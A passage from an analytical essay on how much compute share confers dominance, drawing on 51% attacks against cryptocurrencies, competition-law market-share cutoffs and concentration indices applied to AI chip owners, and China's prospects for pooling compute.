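At a meeting in London that July, GHash.io said it was "not aiming to overcome 39.99%" of the hashrate and would ask miners to move elsewhere if it came close. The meeting's summary, *51% Discussion* (2014), adds that the participants knew of no technical solution they could adopt at the time. A contributor to the Bitcoin Development mailing list replied that, by Nakamoto's formula, a pool with 40 per cent of the hashrate has a 50 per cent chance of reversing a payment after six blocks. The cap kept the pool below a majority, but recipients were not safe at that level.

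### Ethereum Classic: majorities for hire

Ethereum Classic (ETC), a smaller currency, suffered actual attacks. In January 2019 a private pool's hashrate jumped to about ten times its usual level, fell back, and rose again ten hours later. The Next Web's *Ethereum Classic hackers steal over $1.1M with 51% attacks* (2019) reported an analyst's estimate that the pool had around 63 per cent of the network's hashrate. One victim, the exchange Gate.io, lost about 40,000 ETC, worth nearly $200,000. CoinDesk's *Exchange Says 51% Attacker Returned $100K-Worth of Ethereum Classic* (2019) reported that about half the money was later returned without explanation.

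Three larger attacks followed in the summer of 2020.

| Attack | Blocks replaced | Length | Coins spent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | About 100 | Brief surges | 219,500 ETC ($1.1 million) |
| 31 July 2020 | Over 3,500 | 12 hours | 807,260 ETC ($5.6 million) |
| 5–6 August 2020 | 4,236 | 15 hours | About 238,000 ETC ($1.7 million) |
| 29 August 2020 | Over 7,000 | One to two days | Unclear |

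The first of the three attacks followed the four steps described above almost exactly. Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* reports that the attacker withdrew the coins from an exchange, probably OKEx, and began to mine in secret. The hidden blocks contained only 11 transactions, five of which sent the coins to the attacker's own wallets. Meanwhile, the attacker sent the same coins back to the exchange in small amounts on the public chain, and then had hours to sell them before publishing the hidden blocks.

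The attacker did not need to own any mining machines. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic 51% Chain Attack July 31, 2020* estimates that renting the hashrate cost 17.5 bitcoins, assuming the attacker rented everything available on the NiceHash market for half a day. That was about $192,000, roughly a thirtieth of the value of the coins spent twice. The estimate of the attacker's share of the hashrate is also indirect, because nobody measured it during the attack, but a miner with less than half could hardly have outpaced the rest of the network for 12 hours.

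The same miner seems to have carried out the second attack, which Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* links to coins left over from the first. The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020) cites an estimate of two days' worth of mining for the third attack, though 7,000 blocks would take only about one day at the pace of the earlier attacks.

*Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020) found that four pool operators together controlled a majority of Bitcoin's hashrate in February 2020, yet it reported no known attack of this kind on Bitcoin since 2015. Budish (2019), in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, suggests one reason is that Bitcoin's mining machines are too specialised to do anything else. If an attack destroyed the currency's value, the owners would be left with machines of little use, a loss that someone renting hashrate would not bear.

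A small currency is also vulnerable to attack by miners from a larger one that uses the same puzzle. In February 2020, Bitcoin Cash, an offshoot of Bitcoin, had about 4.8 per cent as much hashrate as Bitcoin, so miners with just 5 per cent of Bitcoin's hashrate could have switched over and become a majority there.

### Qubic and Monero: a majority claimed but not sustained

In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain project that directs its miners to outside work, announced a "51% takeover" of the privacy currency Monero. The claim was hard to check because Monero's blocks do not reveal who mined them. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified Qubic's blocks by combining records from several Monero computers, Qubic's instructions to its miners, data from Monero users who monitored its network, and keys that Qubic disclosed after each week. They attributed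 13,782 of the 58,944 observed blocks (23.4 per cent) to Qubic.

Qubic's share approached or exceeded 50 per cent in a few hours but never reached 51 per cent over a whole day or week. Some of the hourly peaks may have been luck, since Monero produces only about 30 blocks an hour. A pool with a steady 35 per cent would find more than half of them in roughly one hour out of 35.

Lee and Kim found strong signs of selfish mining in ten periods, when Qubic's share averaged 28.3 per cent. The pool's blocks tended to reach other miners late, so it won almost no support in ties and γ was close to zero. At that value the threshold is one third, and Eyal and Sirer's model predicts that a pool of Qubic's size would get only 24.6 per cent of the rewards. Qubic got 25.8 per cent, slightly more than predicted but less than it would have earned by mining honestly. Even counting the easier puzzles that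 followed each period, it had 11,045 blocks, 4 per cent fewer than the 11,505 it could have expected by following the rules.

The campaign disrupted Monero, causing many more orphaned blocks and longer stretches of replaced history. It does not seem to have done lasting damage to the price. Monero's coin was 1 per cent lower on 17 October than on 1 August, while Qubic's own coin lost 43 per cent over the same period. Qubic may have valued the publicity more than the rewards, which would also give it a reason to exaggerate its share.

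### What carries over to AI compute

Some of this applies to AI compute. The attacks on Ethereum Classic depended on who directed the machines, not on who owned them, and frontier developers that rent their chips also direct machines they don't own. But briefly renting a majority of AI compute would be much harder, because the largest buyers already want more chips than they can get.

A brief majority can also do permanent harm. The exchange had already paid out when the hidden blocks appeared, so the attacker no longer needed the rented hashrate, which was gone the next day. In AI, a temporary majority would be most worrying if the holder could turn it into a lasting advantage, such as a model that rivals could not match even after catching up in chips.

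GHash.io's majority consisted of machines that other people could withdraw. Similarly, a cloud company's share of compute includes chips that its customers direct, and a coalition's share includes chips that its members could take back. The speed of withdrawal probably differs greatly. Miners left GHash.io within a day in January 2014, whereas moving a large AI developer to another company's data centres would require spare chips there.

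Measured shares can mislead in both settings. In mining, blocks can be counted exactly, but luck distorts shares based on short counts, as with the 72 blocks of June 2014. In AI, the count depends on uncertain estimates of chips. Anyone who reports a majority should at least give the period over which it held, because Qubic's claim looks plausible for certain hours but false over any full day.

One half is decisive in a blockchain because the software makes everyone adopt the branch with the most work and discard the other. If a miner with 51 per cent of the hashrate ignores everyone else's blocks, the other 49 per cent produces nothing of value. No such rule applies to AI chips, so the comparison fails on the point that matters most for the majority threshold. If one company had 51 per cent of the world's AI compute, the owners of the rest could still train models, serve customers and do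 research, and none of that work would be discarded.

Proof of work also guarantees two conditions that have to be assumed when arguing that whoever holds most AI compute can outmatch all rivals combined. Each hash has the same chance of success whoever computes it, so better software cannot make a miner's hashes more likely to win. Honest miners' hashes also count toward one total without any negotiation. AI developers get different amounts of useful work from the same chip, and their efforts do not add up unless they cooperate.

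Some contest in AI might have a similar winner-takes-all structure. Its threshold would then have to be derived from its own rules, as Eyal and Sirer's was, and could be well below one half. Changing only how miners break ties moves their threshold from one third to one quarter.

As a last resort against a hostile majority, Bitcoin's users could also switch to a different puzzle, which would make the attacker's specialised machines useless overnight. Gordon Mohr pointed this out in a comment on Felten's post, and Felten answered that the switch would be costly and that the community might not agree on a replacement. Nobody could do the same to a dominant owner of AI chips, because the chips can run many kinds of model and would keep most of their value after an abuse of power. Fear of ruining its own investment may have restrained GHash.io, but it would therefore probably restrain an AI company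 less.

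## Competition law: how market-share cutoffs are chosen and defended

Judges, legislators and regulators chose competition law's market-share cutoffs, and they have had decades to explain and revise them. Competition law has no equivalent of the software rule that makes one half decisive in a blockchain. The cutoffs range from 30 to 90 per cent, partly because some help to show that a company is already dominant and others help to show that a merger would be harmful.

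### Alcoa: 90, 60 and 33 per cent

The best-known figures come from the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), a case against Alcoa, the only American producer of new aluminium. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a share above 90 per cent was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64 per cent was doubtful, and that 33 per cent was certainly not enough.

Hand took his figures of 33, 64 and over 90 per cent from the different shares Alcoa could have, depending on what counted as the market for aluminium ingot, rather than from dividing a scale into bands.

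| Ingot that Alcoa used in its own products | Recycled metal from other sellers | Alcoa's share |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | Counted | 33% |
| Counted | Counted | 64% |
| Counted | Left out | Over 90% |

Hand chose the last definition. Ingot that Alcoa made into its own products still affected the market, because those products reduced other manufacturers' need for ingot. Recycled metal came largely from aluminium that Alcoa had produced, so the company could allow for future recycling when deciding how much to make. Counting compute involves a similar choice. Google uses some of its chips for its own products and rents out others, and by Hand's reasoning both would count.

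Hand argued that a producer with 90 per cent of the market controls the price within limits, because smaller producers need time to expand and the large one can use its existing plant to hold them back. He gave no reason for doubting 60 per cent or rejecting 33. Kaplow (2011), in *Market Share Thresholds*, uses this passage to argue that using share cutoffs mixes up how much market power a company has with how much the law should require before it intervenes.

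Even a monopoly was not automatically an offence, because Hand exempted a company that became the only one in its market through "superior skill, foresight and industry". Alcoa did not qualify because it had kept adding capacity before anyone else could enter. Its production grew from under 42 million pounds in 1912 to about 327 million in 1934. An AI company that reserved each new generation of chips before its rivals could buy any would be acting similarly, though a modern court might not condemn it.

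### Europe's 50 per cent and Germany's 40

The European Court of Justice settled on a cutoff of one half in *AKZO* (1991), when it treated a Dutch chemical maker's stable market share of about 50 per cent as evidence of dominance, barring exceptional circumstances. The court had defined dominance in *Hoffmann-La Roche v Commission* (1979) as enough economic strength to act largely independently of competitors, customers and consumers.

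The European Commission, which brought the case, had pointed out that AKZO was as large as all its remaining competitors combined. The majority threshold for compute is based on the same comparison. But the Commission listed this comparison alongside six other factors, including AKZO's success in driving off smaller rivals, and the court did not explain why 50 per cent was large enough when 45 might not be. The European Commission's *The Use of Structural Presumptions in Antitrust* (2024) gives a more general defence, that experience and economic theory suggest larger shares usually bring more market power. The Commission accepts that a company can be dominant with a share of 40 to 50 per cent, especially if its competitors are much smaller.

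German law presumes that a company with at least 40 per cent of a market is dominant. The cutoff was one third until 2013. According to Germany's *The Use of Structural Presumptions in Antitrust* (2024), a submission to the same meeting, the legislature raised it because the competition authority's cases had shown that a company with a third of a market was rarely dominant. It is the only one of these cutoffs that a legislature changed in response to a stated record of cases. German law also presumes joint dominance when three or fewer companies together hold 50 per cent, or five or fewer hold two thirds.

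### The concentration index applied to AI chips

US merger rules combine a share cutoff with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

The index is 100² = 10,000 when one company has the whole market and 5 × 20² = 2,000 when five companies have equal shares. Squaring makes large companies count for more than their share. If companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*².

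Under *Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice's 2023 Merger Guidelines, the US agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration and either leaves the index above 1,800 or creates a company with more than 30 per cent of the market. The 30 per cent comes from a 1963 Supreme Court judgment on a merger of Philadelphia banks. The court declined to name the smallest threatening share but was "clear that 30% presents that threat". The agencies first used the 1,800 cutoff in 1982, raised it in 2010 and returned to it in 2023. They cite "experience and evidence developed since" but do not say what the evidence is.

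These tests have survived a change of government. Ferguson (2025), in *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff, kept them in force until any revision, arguing that businesses and courts cannot rely on rules that change with every election. WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reports that the Justice Department did the same and that both agencies left room for later changes. In Europe, new merger guidelines were due by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* (September 2026).

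The table applies the index to AI chips, using the end-2025 ownership estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* and a world total of roughly 20 million H100e.

| Owner | H100e | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 25 |
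| All five | 14.25 million | 71.25% | About 1,240 |

Everyone else owns the remaining 28.75 per cent. Split equally among ten owners, it would add only 83 points to the index. The index would reach 1,800 only if one of these other owners held about 23 per cent of the world's compute, nearly as much as Google. The true figure is therefore probably not far above 1,240, which is well below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market and within the band from 1,000 to 1,800 that the 1982 guidelines called moderately concentrated. The European Commission would be unlikely to object to a merger in such a market if it added fewer than 250 points.

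The result is different under the German presumption of joint dominance. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together hold 55 per cent, and all five companies hold 71 per cent, so both groups exceed the thresholds. The companies could rebut the presumption by showing that they compete substantially with one another. World ownership of AI chips may not be a market in the legal sense, so these comparisons apply the legal thresholds but don't predict how a case would end.

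A merger of Google and Microsoft would fail both American tests, because the merged company would own 42.5 per cent and the deal would add 875 points to the concentration index. A merger of Google and Oracle would pass both, with a share of exactly 30 per cent and an index of about 1,490. If Google owned 5.1 million H100e rather than 5 million, that second merger would exceed 30 per cent and the agencies would presume it illegal. The estimates are not nearly precise enough to detect that difference.

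The index also doesn't track how close any one company is to a majority. A company with 42 per cent whose rivals are all very small produces an index of about 1,764, below the American line, while five companies with 20 per cent each produce 2,000, above it. Anyone worried about one actor overpowering the rest would surely prefer the five equal companies.

### The objection that any number is arbitrary

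Market power rises gradually with share, so no cutoff can separate two different kinds of company. Kaplow (2015), in *Market Definition, Market Power*, gives the standard formula for a large company with many small competitors selling an identical product:

(price − cost) / price = *S* / (*d* + (1 − *S*)*e*)

Here *S* is the large company's share, and cost means the cost of producing one more unit. When the price rises by 1 per cent, buyers purchase *d* per cent less and the competitors produce *e* per cent more. If *d* and *e* are both 2, the company's margin is 16.2 per cent of the price at a share of 49 per cent, and 17.1 per cent at a share of 51 per cent.

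The competitors' ability to expand makes a much bigger difference. With a share of 50 per cent, the margin is 8 per cent if *e* is 8, and 25 per cent if the competitors cannot expand at all. If they cannot expand, a company with only 34 per cent would have a margin of 17 per cent, about the same as the company with 51 per cent had in the earlier example. Rivals of a large chip owner are now close to that position because they cannot easily buy more chips, so a given share of compute probably brings more power over prices than the same share of an ordinary market. Kaplow concludes that share cutoffs are "incoherent" because a share alone does not measure market power.

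Defenders of cutoffs mostly concede that they are imprecise but argue that a clear rule is worth the imprecision. Delegates at a 2024 meeting of competition officials, described in the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on the Use of Structural Presumptions* (2025), generally supported presumptions because they make decisions faster and more predictable, though somewhat less accurate. *Why Rebuttable Structural Presumptions Improve Merger Review* (2024) adds that companies increasingly use delay and obfuscation to defend their mergers. A numerical cutoff gives them less to argue about, but they can still dispute what counts toward their market share, as the three shares calculated for Alcoa show. An AI company could similarly dispute which chips to count.

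A cutoff can also allow for exceptions. The European Commission approved a merger of the appliance makers Arcelik and Whirlpool without conditions because customers had other suppliers, even though the companies' combined share exceeded 50 per cent in several markets. An owner with most of the world's AI compute might similarly show that long contracts commit its chips to competing developers. In Germany, the 40 per cent presumption settles a case only if a full investigation cannot establish whether the company is dominant. In practice, it mainly makes companies hand over evidence early.

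A merger that exceeds a market-share cutoff is not necessarily banned. SZA's *Client Briefing Antitrust* (2026) describes a German merger of two road builders, Strabag and Stumpp, whose combined share of a regional asphalt market was well above 40 per cent. The competition authority approved it in March 2026 on condition that Stumpp first sell one of its asphalt plants.

Regulators can also set a cutoff below the level they fear, as an early warning. This matters when responses are slow, as in the Alcoa case, where almost eight years passed between the government's complaint in 1937 and Hand's judgment. But a lower cutoff also causes more false alarms. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) tested the 2023 US thresholds on simulated mergers and found that they miss fewer harmful mergers than the previous thresholds but flag many more harmless ones.

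### Deriving a cutoff from costs

Kaplow's alternative to share cutoffs is to weigh the consequences of acting correctly against those of acting by mistake. A simple rule of this kind is to act when

*p* > *C* / *L*

where *p* is the probability of serious harm if nobody acts, *C* is the cost of acting and *L* is the loss that acting would prevent. If a measure costs $100 billion and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion, it is worth taking once the probability of that loss exceeds 10 per cent.

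Turning this into a compute share requires an estimate of how the probability rises with the share. Nobody has a good one, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the probability is zero at a share of 20 per cent and rises by half a percentage point with each further point of share, and the loss is $1 trillion.

| Measure | Cost | Act above this probability | Act above this share |
|---|---|---|---|
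| Require reports on chip use | $10 billion | 1% | 22% |
| Limit further chip purchases | $100 billion | 10% | 40% |
| Force the sale of some data centres | $150 billion | 15% | 50% |
| Break up the company | $200 billion | 20% | 60% |

One half is the right cutoff for only one of these measures, and that cutoff would change if the cost of the measure or the size of the loss were different. If the loss were $2 trillion, it would be worth limiting purchases once the company's share reached 30 per cent and breaking up the company at 40 per cent. If limiting purchases only halved the chance of a $1 trillion loss, it would not be worthwhile until the share reached 60 per cent. A government following this rule would probably want several cutoffs, with those for cheap measures such as reporting set well below one half.

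The rule also provides the best reply to the objection that the cutoff is arbitrary, which is that setting it a point or two from the ideal does little harm. At a share of 51 per cent, the expected loss is $155 billion, so a government that failed to force a sale costing $150 billion would be only $5 billion worse off on average. At 60 per cent, the same mistake would cost it $50 billion.

The rule is less helpful when the feared loss is permanent. Some people would value self-government so highly that they would act at almost any share. But acting can also put self-government at risk, because a government that takes control of a company's chips becomes more powerful. Both *C* and *L* are then very large and very uncertain, so their ratio could be almost anything.

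### How competition authorities see AI infrastructure

Although the index for chip owners is modest, authorities are concerned about the companies that supply AI chips and equipment. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* finds that companies at several levels of the supply chain would probably qualify as dominant, because some have near-monopoly shares of particular technologies and high profit margins. Several authorities have opened investigations into chip designers, but none had completed an enforcement action directly concerning AI infrastructure when the OECD wrote.

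The OECD suggests that authorities in such a fast-moving market might look at shares of forward orders rather than the most recent year's sales. For compute, this would mean counting the chips companies have contracted to receive. A buyer's share could then pass a cutoff well before the chips were installed, which would give a regulator time to respond. However, orders can fall through, and much of the information about them is private.

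Merger rules handle some forms of consolidation badly. The OECD describes a growing web of investments and partnerships, many of them too small for compulsory review. FTC staff warned in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could affect access to computing resources and make it harder for developers to switch providers. When Microsoft hired key staff from the AI company Inflection and licensed its technology, the British authority treated the deal as a merger but found it unlikely to harm competition substantially. The German authority found that the deal fell below its thresholds for review.

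Enforcement may also be too slow. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for using rebates to shut out a competitor, and the EU's highest court ruled against the Commission in 2024. A company's share of AI compute could change several times in 15 years.

### What the legal tests leave out

Competition law uses market-share cutoffs to detect power over prices and the ability to shut out competitors. A company could lack both and still have enough compute to be politically dangerous. It might rent out half of its chips at competitive prices and use the other half to run AI systems loyal to a few executives. Its customers would have no grounds for a complaint under competition law.

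Hand thought competition law had political purposes. He pointed to Senator John Sherman, after whom the US law is named, and Congress's concern about "the helplessness of the individual" before great concentrations of capital. He also refused to excuse Alcoa because its profits were moderate, at about 10 per cent, since Congress "did not condone 'good trusts' and condemn 'bad' ones; it forbad all". But he still measured the danger by a share of the aluminium market, which is a poor guide to how many officials or soldiers a company's machines could replace.

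How an actor acquires its compute affects its treatment under competition law far more than it affects the danger. A company that reached 60 per cent by buying chips rather than by merging would not trigger the US merger tests. EU law forbids abusing a dominant position but not holding one. A government that gathered most of the world's compute for its own security programme would generally be outside competition law.

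Competition law can even hinder a response, because rivals that pooled their compute to match a leader, or agreed to limit AI development, could be breaking the law. Some AI companies have sought exemptions for agreements to limit development. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Ferguson doubted in September 2026 that companies asking for both exemptions and more safety regulation were sincere.

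## China's pooled compute: whether a minority share can be enough to dominate

A government can pool its country's compute without a competition authority's approval, and the pooled compute could be stronger than its share of the world total suggests. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that in 2024 the United States had five times as much advanced compute as China, but that the American compute was divided among many companies. Google, the largest holder, had about 15 per cent of the world total and did not use all of it for AI. OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent, and China's DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent.

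In the group's scenario, China starts concentrating its compute in 2026 and puts 10 of its 15 percentage points of world AI compute into one national project. The leading American company grows to between 15 and 20 per cent. It then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, although the United States as a whole still has five times as much as China. The group expects this to keep China three to six months behind through 2028. If the American leader had only 15 per cent and used a third of it for other things, the two projects would have equal compute.

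A project with only 10 per cent of the world's compute might still dominate if its rivals stayed divided, if its software were much better than theirs, or if it kept its chips for research while other developers used theirs to serve customers.

### Why the largest project may matter more than the national total

Competing companies don't lend each other chips for a training run or show each other unfinished research. Suppose one country has 60 per cent of the world's compute, split equally among six companies, and another has 20 per cent in a single project. Each of the six can put at most 10 per cent of the world's compute into a model, while the national project can put in twice as much. The six will also repeat many of each other's experiments. If only the best model matters, the second country could lead with a third of the first country's compute.

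The national total matters more once the models exist. If everyone's models were equally good, the six companies would together run three times as many copies as the national project. They might also try six different approaches, one of which could turn out much better than the national project's.

Pooling may help the training run itself less than this example implies. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that the first stage of training Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts of computing capacity for about two months. The company had gigawatts at the time. Coordinating chips at many sites is difficult, so a developer cannot easily use all its chips for one run. Patel estimates that a leading developer uses about 50 per cent of its compute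 for research, 10 per cent for building the final models and 40 per cent for inference, so a national pool would help mainly with research.

### What China has built since

China's government is building shared infrastructure on which many developers compete, and has not formed the single project that the scenario describes. The official slogan is "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls this arrangement "managed pluralism".

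In June 2026 Chinese officials were drafting a five-year plan for a national network of data centres that would cost about $295 billion and use 80 per cent domestic technology, according to Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*. Nyheter24's *Kina förbereder AI-plan* (2026) reported that state-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of it. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) describes computing as one of six national networks, alongside electricity and water, in a single programme that runs to 2030. Chip supply may be the main obstacle. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warned that the projected 2028 timeline could run into the limits of Chinese chip production.

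The nearest thing to pooling is a plan for a national computing grid. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) quotes Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, on its three stages:

1. A unified database lists the country's computing resources and updates in real time. It already includes about 70 per cent of them.
2. Over the next five years, the grid begins to coordinate tasks among selected participants, at first within companies or between firms that cooperate.
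3. Tasks move freely among providers, which could take one or two decades.

The 70 per cent figure measures something different from the two thirds of Chinese compute that the scenario pools by 2027, although the numbers are close. It counts chips listed in a database, and listing a chip does not let anyone direct it.

Meanwhile, the number of Chinese developers has grown. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that three more big companies, from other parts of the technology industry, had begun to develop models. The AI Futures Project had expected the opposite for 2026.

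The new network could still make pooling easier in a crisis. If state-owned companies ran most of the data centres, Beijing could probably reassign the chips faster than Washington could move chips among private owners. China would then have the option of a pooled project without losing competition and customers in peacetime.

### Divided rivals

Kokotajlo argued in 2019, well before *AI 2027*, that one project could overpower a divided world without innovating faster than everyone else combined. He was answering a common view that a project would have to do so, and that none could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to overpower all others).

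His reply used a simple model in which each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. Each project can build on its own hoard and everything public, so the one with the largest hoard has more to work with than any other, even if the others together discover far more. Kokotajlo also guessed that a 30-year lead would have been decisive during the Industrial Revolution. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years might be enough.

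Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that progress depends more on compute, energy and data than on secret insights. Kokotajlo asked whether one project would then have more compute than the others and pull ahead. Christiano replied that having more than all the others combined would take a large fraction of the world's spending, which only a coalition of states could manage. But Kokotajlo had meant more compute than any other single project, which requires a much smaller share. If the leader had nine equal rivals, it would need more than 10 per cent of the total to be the largest, and more than 50 per cent to have more than all of them combined.

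Christiano also objected to the lower bar, arguing that if a slightly larger project could gain so much more than its rivals, investors would be making an enormous mistake by not giving it more money already. He added that projects buy each other's technology, so one that refused to sell its own would earn less, buy less compute and fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that companies can run on investors' money for years, and that a government could tax the whole economy to fund a secretive project. Christiano accepted that a major power, unlike a company, might pull ahead and win a war. The exchange therefore leaves the argument stronger for a national project such as China's than for a private one.

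Kokotajlo thought rivals would find it difficult to combine against the leader. A large coalition would have to keep its discoveries from the leader, and it would have many more members who might leak them. He pointed out that the second to tenth strongest countries could usually defeat the strongest if they united, and that they seldom do.

A few months later Kokotajlo found a serious mistake in his own argument. He had treated a lead in discoveries as if it were a lead in time. If the leader has hoarded 300 discoveries and its rivals make 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If AI raises the rivals' pace to 1,000 a year, the same hoard puts the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to hoard 3,000 discoveries, which is hard if most of its progress comes from public research.

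Even after this correction, Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a period of rapid AI progress would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. This is one of the few published figures below one half, but it is a guess and refers to research rather than compute. Another participant in the discussion suggested that control of more than half of the world's economic output could serve as an upper limit on what an actor would need, since an actor that strong could win by plain military force.

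On the AI Futures Project's numbers, China would not take the lead just because its rivals were divided. China's project would have 10 per cent of the world's compute, while the largest American company would have at least 15 per cent. Even all of China's compute would come to only 15 per cent.

### Better software

An actor with a small share could make up the difference if its software got more out of each chip. Let *k* be the efficiency of its software divided by the average for its rivals. As with *r* in the discussion of *AI 2027*, an actor with share *s* has more than half of the world's effective compute when *ks* > 1 − *s*, or

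*s* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

The advantage can also be expressed as a lead in time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, rivals would need log *k* / log 3 years to reach the leader's current efficiency.

| Efficiency advantage *k* | Share needed for half of effective compute | Equivalent lead in time |
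|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None |
| 1.5 | 40% | 4 months |
| 2 | 33% | 8 months |
| 3 | 25% | 1 year |
| 10 | 9% | 2 years |

A national project with 10 per cent of the world's compute would need *k* = 9 to match everyone else combined, but only *k* = 1.5 to match a single rival with 15 per cent, or *k* = 2 to match one with 20 per cent.

The best evidence on the size of these gaps comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper compares the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separates the effect of compute from the effects of release date, developer and individual model.

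Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so a developer cannot count on repeating its best work. On a difficult mathematics test, the gap within one company grew to 186 times.

With *k* = 60, a share of about 1.6 per cent would give an actor more than half of effective compute. Microsoft has not come to dominate AI in this way, partly because the large gaps are mostly among smaller models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the very best models' performance to training compute. Between the first and last periods they studied, the compute used to train the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in algorithms were worth a factor of 7.5. They conclude that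 no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

Their results also show that a given *k* adds little performance. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A developer whose model scored 50 per cent could therefore expect about 59 per cent with three times the efficiency, and 69 per cent with ten times. That gain may or may not matter in a contest between states.

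Efficient small models could matter more for how many AI workers an actor can run. Among the major developers, the training compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold over the period. A smaller model also usually takes fewer chips to run. An actor that could match its rivals' models at a third of the size might run about three times as many copies on the same chips, even if it never had the best model.

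How long a software lead lasts depends on how well the leader keeps its secrets. The AI Futures Project thinks secrets leak too quickly for a large gap to open between America and China. Developers learn from published papers, from querying rivals' models and from hiring rivals' researchers, and some steal secrets. The group says this is why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. In the table, a one-year lag corresponds to *k* = 3 at most, and less if part of the lag comes from having fewer chips.

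More recent support comes from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers extract them through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. The committee's members are American politicians with a case to make against Chinese models, but if they are right, anyone who sells access to a model also gives away part of the lead.

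Developers could get better at keeping their advances secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that private data, and innovations that work only with one company's own models and hardware, might not spread to competitors. In its model, developers with small budgets still catch up in the long run, provided some progress remains public. That may be too late if the leader needs only a year to become dominant.

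Current evidence does not show that China leads in software. The AI Futures Project says that Western models released around the same time as DeepSeek's R1, in early 2025, probably offered more performance for the price. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise finds no strong evidence that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2 are more efficient. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put America's possible lead at up to nine months. If software accounted for all nine months, *k* would be about 0.44 for China, and China would need 70 per cent of the world's compute to have half of the effective total.

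### Exclusive use

A company with millions of customers needs chips to serve them and cannot use those chips for research. A government project has no customers to lose, so it could use all its chips for research and training.

This could reverse the order of the largest projects. An American company with 15 per cent of the world's compute that followed Patel's split would use 60 per cent of its share, or 9 per cent of the world total, for research and building models. A Chinese project that used its entire 10 per cent for the same purposes would be slightly ahead. If the American company's share were 20 per cent, it would use 12 per cent of the world total for these purposes and be ahead again.

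Matching all the rivals together would be harder. Suppose they hold 30 per cent of the world's compute (an invented figure), and the remaining chips do work unrelated to new models. The rivals then spend 18 points on research and training. The project with 10 points could pass them if it were twice as efficient, because its effective total would be 20. With a tenth of the world's chips and a software lead of only about eight months, the project would be doing more than half of the world's effective AI research. American developers probably have better software, so one of them is more likely than China to achieve this.

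The advantage would last only as long as the rivals kept serving their customers. If they moved all 30 points to research, the project would need *k* = 3. But they would give up the revenue that pays for new chips, and Patel thinks the main reason to run such a large inference business is to fund a larger training fleet.

Patel believes the leading American developers have already begun to move compute from customers to research. He infers this from Anthropic's revenue, which grew more slowly in the months before the interview even though the company kept adding chips. Lower prices or weaker demand could also explain the slowdown. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI show a shift from research to customers between 2024 and 2025.

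*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, discusses exclusive use of AI models as well as chips. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI automated AI research and progress sped up, a delay of a few months could put everyone else far behind. The leader could then prolong its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their projects.

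Compute can also become concentrated inside a project. Forethought warns that senior figures could direct more compute to their own work and demand access to models that their colleagues cannot use. If a few executives controlled a tenth of the compute at a company with 20 per cent of the world's total, they would have 2 per cent of the world's compute, but they might have the world's most capable AI.

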